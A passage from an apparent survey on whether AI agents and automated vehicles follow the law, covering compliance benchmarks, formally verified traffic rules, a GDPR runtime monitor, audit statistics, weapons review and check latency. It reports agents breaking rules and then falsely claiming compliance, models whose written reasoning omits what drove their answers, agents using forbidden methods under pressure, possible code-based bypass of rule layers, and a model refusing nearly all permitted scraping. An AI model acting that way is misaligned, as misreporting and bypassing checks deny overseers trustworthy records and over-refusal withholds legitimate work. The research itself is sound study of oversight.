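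Compliance rose sharply when the researchers pasted the text of both documents into the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 then left 83.6% of the sites alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.2% and GPT-5.2 73.9%, but Qwen3 Max only 2.9%. Together with the results of Lee and colleagues, this suggests that agents follow a rule in their instructions more reliably than one they have to look up. Neither team tested statutes. If the pattern also holds for statutes, it weakens the argument that software can cover far more law by reading it, because developers can paste only a few provisions into an agent's instructions and the agent must look up the rest.

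A high compliance rate can also come from refusing everything. When the researchers told the agents to ignore the terms, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that forbid scraping, but it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the 269 sites that don't forbid it.

Agents break rules even when they don't need to. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had 11 models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a pool of 100 public-domain and 100 copyrighted images. A suitable lawful image was always available. With a plain request, the models chose a copyrighted image in 38% to 50% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from picking one image at random. When the user asked them to respect copyright, the rate fell to between 10% and 25%. Hui and colleagues then read the records of 100 breaches by three of the models. In about 45, the agent had never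 opened the file's copyright notice; in about 25, it had read the notice and then overridden or forgotten it; and in about 10, it had put the user's wishes first.

Two other benchmarks give agents the rule from the start, in their prompts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) sets a performance target that conflicts with the agent's constraints, and *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from legal and regulatory documents.

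### What the tests leave open

Where these tests had a certain answer, the legal question was easy. Hui and colleagues labelled every image as copyrighted or free and excluded cases where a fair use defence was plausible. Lee and colleagues wrote their own rules and made sure that no exception applied. Imperial and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the websites and checked a sample by hand, finding about 98% agreement. Those labels show what each site forbids, but not whether a court would enforce the prohibition.

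In hard cases, there was no certain answer to test the models against, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted the party that had won in court as correct. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. These rates are weak evidence against the models, because the judges had disagreed among themselves. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) questions whether there is always a correct answer. It discusses Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Critics have mostly doubted that a model can supply the correct meaning, and fewer have asked whether the word has only one. A test of obedience to the solid-line rule would therefore show only whether the model obeyed the tester's reading of "necessary".

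The workplace scenarios are also artificial in ways that could push the rates up or down. The people who could have approved an exception were always away, and the agents could not message anyone, whereas in a real office an agent could often ask. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues created the pressure with prompts and did not test models whose training had made them persistent. They cite OpenAI's report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Those agents had been trained to persist, rarely gave up, and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. Lee and colleagues also tested no proprietary models, so their rates may not apply to the agents most companies buy. Finally, the agents in the study could always comply by stopping, which a car in traffic cannot do.

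Two of the teams compared agents with people, but not with lawyers. In the scraping test, 180 members of the public decided whether to press a button to scrape each site. With a plain request, they left 48.9% of the forbidden sites alone, far more than the agents did, but also 38.9% of the permitted ones. Even with a strong legal warning, the figures were 65.1% and 45.8%, so people were cautious but not good at telling the sites apart. Claude, with the documents in its prompt, left 83.6% of the forbidden sites alone and only 8.2% of the permitted ones. Among the 176 participants in the copyright test, those whom the researchers asked to respect copyright chose a copyrighted image at most 6.6% of the time, less often than any model.

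The Thai examiners are the only legal experts these researchers compared directly with models, and they were marking essays. We don't know how often a lawyer would release the grant payment with one signature missing and a user waiting for the money.

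## Verification before use and audit afterwards

Agents can break a rule and then report that they kept it, so an organisation that runs them needs better evidence than their own reports. It can gather some of that evidence by verifying the agents before use, and the rest by auditing them after they have acted.

A company can do verification well and audit badly, or the reverse. Engineers could prove that a car's rule layer never permits a crossing while `safe` is false, but sell the car without a log, so nobody could reconstruct a particular crossing. Another maker could record everything an untested car does and learn after a collision exactly how it broke the law. Verification relies on assumptions about cases that have not happened yet, while audit examines real events too late to prevent them.

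### The argument for a fixed layer

The usual case for a fixed rule layer is that it makes both tasks easier. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can read the layer's rules and compare them with the law.
2. Every relevant action passes through the layer.
3. The layer receives correct facts.
4. Therefore, anyone who checks the layer can show that the software acts lawfully.

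An advantage of readable rules is that a lawyer who thinks half a minute is too short a wait can find the number and object to it. But a reader can easily miss an error such as the one in the Queensland test for "the centre of the road", which no vehicle on a two-lane road can satisfy. Rules also interact, and the Queensland example with the long turning vehicle involved 38 atoms, which allow about 275 billion combinations of true and false. That is too many for a person to read through, though a program can search them for conflicts. Trained lawyers also encode the same statute differently, so a reader who finds the code sensible has learned only that it matches one interpretation.

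Whether every action passes through the layer depends on the system. In a car, engineers can route all steering and braking commands through one component. An agent that can write and run its own code may bypass the check, as Kaptein and colleagues concede. A layer that checks only proposed actions also misses failures to do something the law requires, such as deleting a customer's data at her request. The designers have to add a separate check for each such duty, for instance a timer that starts when the request arrives. The car behind the van needs one too, because waiting may be unlawful but involves no proposed manoeuvre for the layer to check.

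The premise about correct facts is the weakest, because even a complete proof of the layer's rules leaves it untested.

### Proving that a gap is safe

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) applies proof to part of the German rule on overtaking, using Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The team, which included lawyers, dealt with three duties: a driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone coming up behind, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the overtaken vehicle.

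The researchers first turned these duties into temporal logic and left terms such as "safe distance" undefined:

```
G ( begin-overtaking   →  sd-rear )
G ( merging            ↔  safe-to-return )
G ( finish-overtaking  →  sd-rear )
```

`sd-rear` means that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind it, and ↔ means that one side is true exactly when the other is. The team concluded from German court decisions and commentaries that a driver may make a following car slow down if that car can do so safely. They could therefore use safe distance as the test for both "endanger" and "obstruct".

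They then had to define a safe distance, for which German law gives no figure. The decisive point is whether the following vehicle could stop behind the one in front if that vehicle braked hard without warning. If both can brake equally hard, the gap between them has to be larger than d:

```
d  =  v·δ  +  v²/2b  −  u²/2b
```

Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle, u is the speed of the front vehicle, δ is the rear vehicle's reaction time, and b is the rate at which both can brake. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop, and the third is the distance the front vehicle covers while braking. Vehicles with different brakes need further formulas, because they may collide before either has stopped. Rizaldi and colleagues distinguished five cases and proved in Isabelle that their checker reports a gap as safe exactly when the two vehicles would not collide.

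In the paper's numerical example, an automated car starts at 16.7 metres per second (about 60 km/h) and overtakes a vehicle travelling at 11.1 metres per second (about 40 km/h). All vehicles react within one second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car returned to the right lane at its starting speed, the formula would require a gap of 11.1 + 7.7 − 17.4, or about 1.4 metres. If the driver behind took 1.5 seconds to react, it would require 6.9 metres. People have to choose the reaction time, and the proof is valid for either value. The proof does not establish whether a court would accept 1.4 metres as a safe distance.

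The team tested the three formulas on a simulated manoeuvre by an existing controller. The manoeuvre satisfied the first and third but broke the second, because at some moments the car had room to return but was not merging. It passed when the researchers replaced ↔ with → in the second formula, which then only prohibited merging too early. They had interpreted "as soon as possible" as the first instant at which the gap is large enough. The failure is stronger evidence of a problem with that interpretation than with the controller, because with the figures above, the interpretation could oblige a driver to pull in 1.4 metres ahead of a slower vehicle.

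The run checked only one trajectory, so it did not prove that the car always obeys the rule. It also used a computer's rounded numbers, whereas the proof concerns exact ones. The researchers wanted to do audits by running the same formulas on data from a vehicle's black box. They assumed the box would record the movements of other road users as well as the car's own.

Later work has brought proofs closer to the software that runs in a car. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi and Immler (2020) provide a proven definition of safe distance for the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They also intend the definition to be used for checking a car's planned path while it drives. *Slow Down Move Over* starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe driving, proves that cars following the model do not collide in the direction of travel,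 and extends the proof to Python code.

### A correct rule applied to a false fact

Suppose a fleet's rule layer is perfect, but its perception software wrongly reports "road clear" once in every 10,000 encounters with a stopped van (an invented rate). In a million encounters, the cars would make about 100 unlawful crossings. The log would record each one as lawful, with `safe` true and r2 defeating r1.

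An auditor who reread the log would find no breach, because the layer applied the right rule to the fact it received. To find the 100 crossings, she would have to compare the log with independent evidence, such as stored camera images or a complaint from a motorcyclist who had to brake. The errors might also cluster. If low sun causes them, most of the 100 could occur on a few west-facing roads, where the risk would be much higher than average.

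### A monitor for data protection

In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) measured the effect of such errors on a fixed layer for AI agents. They built C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's steps against four duties in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools and turns each run into a list of events. These events are of six kinds: a user's message, the agent's message, a tool call, a tool's reply, a consent and an erasure request.

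The monitor labels each event with the kinds of personal data in it, such as an email address or a health record, and with its purposes, such as support or marketing. The purposes come mainly from a policy in which the developers assign each tool to a purpose. The kinds of data come from an extractor, which is software that searches messages and tool calls for personal data. The monitor then checks four conditions:

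- **Consent.** Before the agent processes data for a purpose that requires consent, the list must contain a consent for that purpose.
- **Purpose limitation.** The policy must declare every purpose that an event serves.
- **Data minimisation.** A tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purpose needs.
- **Erasure.** After a person's erasure request, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

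In one example, a shopper writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign her up. The agent tries to send a marketing email. Only the shop's opt-in mechanism can create a consent event, so the monitor finds none and blocks the call. In other cases, the monitor can remove an unnecessary item, such as a date of birth, and let the rest of the call through. It keeps an audit record of every event, including blocked ones, with the verdict on each.

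Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline's customer service agent, an agent with access to medical records, and one that registers new bank customers. All used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the researchers set them up to carry out requests without refusing, so that the results would depend on the monitor alone. For each agent, they ran 400 dialogues designed to provoke a breach, 100 for each duty. For half of the dialogues, a program wrote variations of the request, and the other half began with a hostile prompt from a published collection. The table gives the share of dialogues in which the agent committed the breach without the monitor.

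| Duty | Shopping | Airline | Medical | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 100% | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| Purpose limitation | 59% | 49% | 73% | 58% |
| Data minimisation | 90% | 89% | 85% | 42% |
| Erasure | 50% | 32% | 40% | 48% |

With the monitor running and no errors in the labels, none of these breaches got through. The monitor raised no false alarms in 400 harmless dialogues. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in each event separately, let through nearly all the breaches of consent, since nothing in a marketing email, for example, shows whether the customer agreed to receive it.

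Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect detection rate follows from how they built the monitor. If the labels are right and the condition is coded properly, the monitor cannot miss a breach. In a more informative test, they corrupted the labels at random. Deleting labels made the monitor miss breaches, and adding wrong ones made it raise false alarms. The table shows the worst result for any agent and duty.

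| Error rate in the labels | Breaches missed, at most | False alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Purpose limitation was the exception. The monitor missed no breaches of it at any error rate, because the researchers deleted only labels for kinds of data. This suggests that developers should extract facts from free text only when they cannot take them from a declared policy. Random errors also do less harm than real ones, because an extractor that fails to recognise an address in one format will fail every time, and a user who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. The extractor in the tests was a simple stand-in that matched text patterns.

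The monitor can also be wrong about the law. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the breaches. It agreed with their classification in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity over when a company needs consent to use a support channel for another purpose. The erasure condition covers only part of the duty, since it prohibits later disclosures but does not check whether the company deleted the data.

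### Testing software that reasons

Nobody can read or prove a language model's interpretation of "necessary" in the way that engineers can check a rule layer, so its makers have to test it on a sample of cases. Suppose that a model completes n independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

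```
(1 − p)ⁿ  =  0.05,   so   p  ≈  3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a violation, the engineers can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule in no more than 1 case in 1,000. In a million encounters, that could still mean 1,000 unlawful crossings. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 trials without a violation. A similar calculation applies when there are a few violations. Lee and colleagues observed GLM 5.3 breaking the rule in 2 of 194 runs under pressure, which puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3%, three times the observed rate.

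The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers produce 3,000 trials by rewording 30 scenes a hundred times each, and the model's errors depend mostly on the scene, the engineers learn little more than they would from 30 trials, for which the limit is 10%. The trials also have to resemble the cases that the model will meet. One reason makers choose software that reasons is that they expect it to meet cases nobody foresaw, and those cases are missing from the sample because nobody knew to include them.

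The result also applies only to the version tested. If the developers retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, they cannot rely on the earlier trials unless they can show that the change did not affect its behaviour. A company that rents its model from another firm may not know when the model has changed.

The same arithmetic applies to a fixed layer, because its makers can also test its sensors only on a sample. It applies to audits too. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 100 false entries in a log of a million, an auditor would have to compare about 30,000 entries with the camera images. But for each entry she has to decide only whether the road was clear, which she can usually see in the image. To check a model's decisions in the same way, she would also have to decide whether each crossing was necessary, and reasonable auditors might disagree about that.

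### The records each design leaves

The four combinations of design leave different evidence behind.

| Design | What the makers can record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule layer | Proposed action, facts, rules applied and their version | Run the rules again and get the same verdict |
| Separate model that judges legality | Proposed action, description of the scene, legal text, verdict | Run the model again, possibly with a different verdict |
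| Rule trained into the planner | Sensor data and the action | Judge the action, without a rule to inspect |
| Planner that reads the law | Sources it retrieved, its written reasoning and the action | Compare the reasoning with the action |

To make their monitor's verdicts reproducible, Kahani and colleagues wrote three versions of its policy, each in a different language: one for the program that runs with the agent, one that an outside auditor can run on a stored record with standard software, and one in temporal logic. The auditor's version agreed with the running program on all 720 generated records, and the temporal logic version agreed on all 400 that they compared. An auditor can therefore check the company's verdicts without relying on the company's program, although all three versions use the same interpretation of the GDPR.

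A separate model at an enforcement point can leave almost as full a record, but its decisions are harder to reproduce because a model may give different answers to the same legal question. The auditor also needs the version of the model that made the decision, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time a case reaches court.

A planner that writes out its reasoning seems to offer an auditor more than any of these, provided the auditor can check that the written reasons caused the action. One way to check is to change a suspected cause and run the case again. If the car crosses the line when its passenger is late and waits when the passenger is on time, the lateness influenced the decision, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

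*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of this kind. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and quiz questions are very different from traffic law, but the experiment shows that a model's reasoning can leave out the factor that determined its answer.

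The legal tests provide less direct evidence. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme showed a legal expert contradictory answers from a model. The answers were equally sound, so neither analysis explained why the model had reached its conclusion. The agents in the scraping test often gave no reason.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In most of the breaches that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the agent had written down the rule before breaking it, so it had not simply overlooked it. The false claims of compliance came later, in the final reports. An auditor should therefore give more weight to what an agent wrote before it acted than to its later account, and should check both against the record of its tool calls.

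A fixed layer's record does not raise this doubt about the layer's verdict. If the record shows that r2 defeated r1, that is why the layer let the car cross, because the program has no other way to reach a verdict. But the record does not explain why the planner proposed crossing, and an investigator would find that as hard to establish as with any other planner.

### Legal review of weapons

Armed forces already have a procedure for checking weapons, including software, against the law before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) explains. In practice, reviewers examine the weapon's normal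 or expected use, and they do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

Reviewers of an ordinary weapon can presume that soldiers will use it lawfully. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, in their chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, argue that this presumption fails when software carries out part of the targeting decision. Reviewers then have to examine how the software applies the law as well as what the weapon does. If a program selects computers to attack, for example, they would have to establish whether it can distinguish a military network from a civilian one.

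Reviewers need the makers to express legal standards as numbers that a test can measure, such as 98% or 99% certainty that a target is a military objective. The makers must also supply test results, with a level of confidence that reflects how many tests they ran. Above all, reviewers must be able to predict the software's effects. Tattersall and Copeland put more weight on effects than on code, partly because the code may run to millions of lines.

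One proposal is to test autonomous cyber weapons in five stages. Reviewers would first examine the training data and the parts of the code that apply the law. They would then test the software on a replica of the target device, in a simulated network, on a physical scale model and, where possible, in live conditions. The early stages matter more than they would for a missile, because a program built for a single operation is unlikely to report back on how it performed.

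Tattersall and Copeland do not think that the law requires the software to explain its decisions. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), which concerns software for American combat aircraft, treats explainability, predictability and traceability as essential to an effective review. The evidence about models' stated reasons supports focusing on effects, because a convincing explanation may leave out what caused the action. Reviewers still need logs to trace an unexpected effect to the software or data that produced it. Companies can make this difficult by keeping their algorithms secret even from the government that buys them.

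An update can require a new legal review. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide by legal experts to the international law of cyber operations, calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects the same. With a fixed rule layer, reviewers can see what changed. If an update lowers the required certainty from 99% to 90%, only one number changes, and a lawyer can immediately recognise the change as significant. With a retrained model, reviewers may have to repeat the tests to learn whether the change was minor.

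Some software also changes without an update because it learns while in use, so its behaviour may drift from what the reviewers approved. Tattersall and Copeland expect the review of such software to become continuous and to use data from training and operations. Modular systems may need further tests, because approving each program separately does not show that control passes safely and lawfully from one to another. In April 2026, for example, a test aircraft switched during flight between autonomy programs from three companies.

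The procedure has an important weakness as a model for civilian software. Each state reviews its own weapons, and its conclusion does not bind any other state. A carmaker that reviewed its own rule layer would similarly have an obvious interest in the result.

### Who answers for a wrong interpretation

If software acts on a wrong interpretation of the law, responsibility could fall on whoever encoded the rule, developed the software or deployed it. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argued that if people can prove that an autonomous vehicle always satisfies the traffic rules, "it cannot be held responsible in a collision".

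Such a proof would be strong evidence that the car followed the rules as encoded, but it would not help settle whether the encoding was right. A court may still decide that half a minute was too short a wait, or that nobody should have assumed a reaction time of one second.

A fixed layer makes it easier to find out who made the mistake. If the lawyers approved a bad test for "necessary", the signed specification will contain it. If an engineer coded a good test wrongly, the code will differ from the specification. If a taxi company failed to install a correction, the log will show an old version of the rules. But the roles can overlap. Kahani and colleagues allow companies to replace the monitor's interpretation of the GDPR with their own, and a company that does so both writes and deploys the rule.

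When a model's interpretation of the law causes harm, nobody has chosen that particular interpretation. The developer trained the model, the deployer wrote its instructions, and the legislature left the wording vague, so each can blame the others. It seems reasonable to hold responsible whoever chose to let the model interpret the law, which will usually be the deployer. A deployer that rents a model cannot examine it as closely as the developer can, so before making that choice it would need the developer's test results and a contract that makes the developer share the cost if those results were misleading.

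Military practice also places responsibility on the user. According to *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict*, machines do not incur legal liability, and states cannot pass their obligations under the laws of war to their suppliers, though they can write those obligations into contracts. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. In a discussion reported in the article, experts concluded that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways. A commander can do this only if she receives the software's records in time to stop it.

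Deeks (2020) argues in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that civilian policymakers and lawyers from a range of agencies should help develop the rules for autonomous cyber tools, because decisions that could lead to conflict may otherwise shift towards defence ministries. A wider group is more likely to notice a doubtful interpretation before anyone uses it. However, involving more people can also make it harder to identify afterwards who wrote the rule, unless one official has to sign the final version.

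## Which design is faster

A fixed rule layer makes each decision much faster than a model that reasons about the law, often several hundred times faster. Reasoning software is quicker to build and to extend to new law, although testing can take up much of the time saved. Both designs can also lose time waiting for a person or an outside service, and which one loses more depends on how often each needs their input.

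### Time for each decision

A rule check takes little time. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules that a program checks before an agent acts. For agents that write and run code, a check took 2.83 milliseconds on average, and the whole run lasted 25.4 seconds. For agents doing household tasks, a check took 1.11 milliseconds on average, and the whole run lasted 9.82 seconds. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a rule layer for customer-service agents, and it needed only 3 microseconds per decision.

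*Parallax* (2026) gives a median of 2.1 seconds for a model's judgement and less than a millisecond for matching an action against written patterns. The model is slower because it has to read the proposed action and generate its verdict piece by piece. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) timed two models that check an agent's steps. Their own model, which wrote a reason with each verdict, took 1.57 seconds per step, while Llama Guard 3, which answered only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), the fastest language model that judged tool calls took about 0.49 seconds.

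Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to renew a company's supplier contracts, and each action takes 3.75 seconds, as in Chen and colleagues' test. Without checks, the agent finishes in 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes. The table shows how much time each kind of check would add if it examined every action.

| Check | Time per action | Added over 200 actions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer of Yu and colleagues | 0.003 ms | 0.0006 s | Negligible |
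| Rules in *AgentSpec* | 2.83 ms | 0.6 s | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, timed by Chen and colleagues | 0.15 s | 30 s | 4% |
| Fastest model judge in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* | 0.49 s | 98 s | 13% |
| Model with reasons, by Chen and colleagues | 1.57 s | 314 s | 42% |
| Model judge in *Parallax* | 2.1 s | 418 s | 56% |

The delay also depends on how often the model runs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that decides most actions with fixed checks and sends 3.1% of all actions to a model, which takes 1.2 seconds per call. At that rate, about six of the 200 actions would need the model, and the calls would add about 7.4 seconds in total.

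These systems ran on different hardware, and they checked for danger, attacks or breaches of company policy, not for compliance with statutes. A model that had to read a statute and the cases on it would probably be slower. Some fixed checks also take longer than a few milliseconds. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a tool in which a model translates an agent's written instructions into logic, and a solver, a program that searches for contradictions, then checks what the agent does. The whole process takes 4.38 seconds. The translation takes 92.5% of that time, but developers can store and reuse it. The solver's check takes 0.27 seconds.

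A planner that reads the rules itself needs no separate check, so it can be the fastest design. Yu and colleagues ran a simulated airline agent that had the airline's policy in its instructions. It took 20.1 seconds per conversation on its own and 21.3 seconds with their rule layer. When a second model read the whole conversation before each change to a booking, the time rose to 37.1 seconds. Without a check, the agent completed no more tasks than it did with the rule layer, and 66.3% of its changes broke the policy, compared with 2.6% under the rule layer. The 66.3% figure falls to 36.8% if the policy is read as letting one "yes" from a customer cover several changes.

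Since the rule layer decides in microseconds, most of that extra second probably came from the agent planning again after a refusal. Such delays can be much longer than the check itself, so a fixed design can decide much faster and still finish a task no sooner. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares average times for whole tasks in retail and airline service. An unrestricted agent took 333 seconds, one with AgentSpec's rules took 409, one with the paper's own system of fixed constraints took 480, and one with a guard that runs a second model took 494. On shorter, adversarial tasks, the paper's system took 50 seconds and the guard model took 44.

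Whether a second or two matters depends on the task. The contracts agent can take another five minutes without causing a problem. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 21 metres in 1.57 seconds, and about 4 centimetres in 2.83 milliseconds. A model has plenty of time to assess whether crossing the solid line is necessary while the car waits behind the delivery van, but no time to do so once the car is in the oncoming lane and a motorcycle appears.

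Language models can also be too slow for robots that work beside people. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot. Their median times per command ranged from 1.26 to 5.9 seconds, but one of the safety tests allowed only 500 milliseconds. The paper concludes that fixed monitors on the robot should handle every time-critical limit and the model should make only decisions that can wait for the next turn of a conversation.

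### Time to build and to cover new law

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats any check that calls a second model as suspect, because the call adds delay and the second model can be as inconsistent as the first. When a check requires reasoning in ordinary language, the framework recommends turning that reasoning into a fixed rule or classifier beforehand, which makes the check faster but takes more preparation.

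Few people have published how long it takes to encode a statute. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, reports that programmers and tax lawyers encoded about 15% of Section 121 of the US tax code, on the sale of a home, in four two-hour sessions. If one programmer and one lawyer attended each session, that is 16 person-hours, and the whole section would take a little over 100 at the same pace. A lawyer on the project considered the section one of the hardest in the tax code, so other sections should take less time. The team thought a small group could encode the entire tax code in a few years. The three coders who worked on the Australian Copyright Act each had up to 7.5 hours to encode four exceptions.

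The strongest argument that reasoning software is faster is that copying Section 121 into a model's instructions takes minutes, and adding a second country's tax law takes a few more. The argument is weaker if the makers want to know how well the model applies the text. Putting an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate takes 3,000 error-free trials. If a lawyer spends two minutes (an invented figure) judging each answer, that is 100 hours of work, about as long as encoding the section takes. Makers of a rule layer also have to test it, but the layer returns the same verdict whenever the encoded facts are the same, so they can reuse a lawyer's judgement of one case for every case with those facts.

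The advantage of letting the software reason is therefore largest for an agent that may need any of a thousand provisions but will rarely use most of them. Nobody would pay to encode them all, and the makers may accept less assurance about the rare ones. The advantage is smallest for software that applies the same few provisions millions of times, such as a car's software applying the rules for overtaking.

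Language models can also speed up the encoding. Yu and colleagues' program turned the airline's policy into rules with 40 model calls, which were free on their own computers and cost $1.02 with a commercial model. The rules did not perform significantly worse than a set written by hand. However, when the researchers switched off the program's automatic checks, 8 of its 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could never work. One retail rule blocked every action until the customer had proved her identity, including the actions that would have let her prove it.

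Even with the checks, the program drew rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. All three researchers work for the company that developed the program. A company policy is also much easier to encode than a statute.

Models have a weaker record of writing rules for traffic law. In *AgentSpec*, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a simulated driverless car, and they prevented the breach in five of eight scenarios. One traffic law limited the car to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the model's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. Another rule made the car stop abruptly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule made it follow or overtake smoothly. A model can draft rules quickly, but someone who knows the law has to check them for errors.

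### Time spent waiting for an answer

A rule layer can run on the same machine as the planner, so it works without a connection. A model on a provider's servers depends on the network and the provider. Makers can avoid this by running a small model locally, but most small models are poor at judging actions. Chen and colleagues tested three general-purpose models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, at most a tenth the size of many larger models. Each approved more than half of the actions on which the agent should have asked a person. The researchers' own model, equally small but trained for this task, approved about 5%.

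A rule layer has to ask a person, or refuse, when an action depends on a term whose meaning nobody could fix beforehand. AgentSpec lets developers write such questions into a rule, which then adds a delay until the person replies. In the example of the 200 actions, the rule layer saves about 313 seconds compared with Chen and colleagues' model. One question that takes six minutes to answer would make the rule layer slower overall. Reasoning software is faster in that case, provided that its answer is good enough to replace the person's.

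But models that check actions also add delay by requesting confirmation. Chen and colleagues' model requested it for about 5% of the actions it should simply have approved. If all 200 actions were routine, that would mean around ten unnecessary requests. If each took a minute to answer, they would add more time than the model's own checks.

### Responding to an intrusion

Speed matters most in cyber defence. If a program that protects a country's electricity network detects an intruder sending commands from a server abroad, the program could isolate the network's machines, block the traffic or disable the server.

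*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) points out that software may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, whereas authorisation procedures take minutes or hours. The paper calls this mismatch the "governance latency gap". The gap is a good reason to let software act without a person's approval, but not a reason to prefer software that does its own legal reasoning over a fixed rule layer.

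Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish playbooks, which carry out a predetermined response, from agentic systems, which choose among several responses according to context. They expect agentic systems to choose within milliseconds. A small trained classifier might manage that, but the language models timed above could not. For now, only something close to a playbook can respond within milliseconds. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage, and their electricity example is hypothetical and includes no measurements.

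Isolating machines and blocking traffic raise few questions of international law. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that a state may use autonomous software whose effects stay within its own territory or jurisdiction, and may block hostile traffic from abroad because it controls its own infrastructure. Lawyers can therefore approve a fixed rule that lists which machines the program may isolate, which addresses it may block and for how long.

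The list needs care because actions can have effects elsewhere. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that isolating a substation may disrupt neighbouring systems across a border, and that blocking traffic may affect outside operators before anyone can warn them. A rule for a shared grid should therefore name the machines that the program may not isolate on its own. Operators already set limits of this kind. They typically require a person's authorisation before defence software can change the logic of protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment.

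Disabling the server is much harder to justify. Haataja imagines a program called Chaos that detects an attack on state A, fails to stop it by blocking, and then acts against computers in state B. If Chaos only traced the source to gather intelligence, few states would call that a violation. But disrupting the computers would raise several legal questions, and a fixed rule can settle only part of each.

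| Question | What a fixed rule can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A ban on entering systems abroad | How serious an effect has to be to count as a breach |
| Attribution | Technical signs that link an attack to a source | Whether a state is legally responsible for it |
| Armed attack | A threshold for measurable damage | Whether the real-world harm is grave enough |
| Necessity | Whether blocking has failed | Whether peaceful means would work |
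| Proportionality | Limits on the type and duration of the response | Whether the response fits its lawful aim |

States disagree even about the first question. According to Haataja, the positions of France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates their sovereignty. New Zealand does not consider every intrusion a violation, and the United Kingdom does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. A developer could encode the strictest view, but then the program would never disable a foreign server.

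If the response amounted to a use of force, state A would have to justify it as self-defence. Chaos would need to establish that state B was responsible for an armed attack and that force was necessary and proportionate. Haataja thinks programmers could encode some of these thresholds, but that others involve political and strategic factors "not amenable to coding". The problem is worse if Chaos finds hostile software that has not yet done anything, because it would then have to predict an attack, although deleting the software might be enough to prevent one.

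A language model could at least read about those political factors and weigh them, but much of the evidence does not exist in the first seconds. Someone has to investigate whether the server belongs to a hospital whose computers the attackers have taken over, and ask state B's government whether it would shut the server down itself. A model that reads quickly still has to wait for those answers, so reasoning software has no speed advantage where the legal judgement is hardest.

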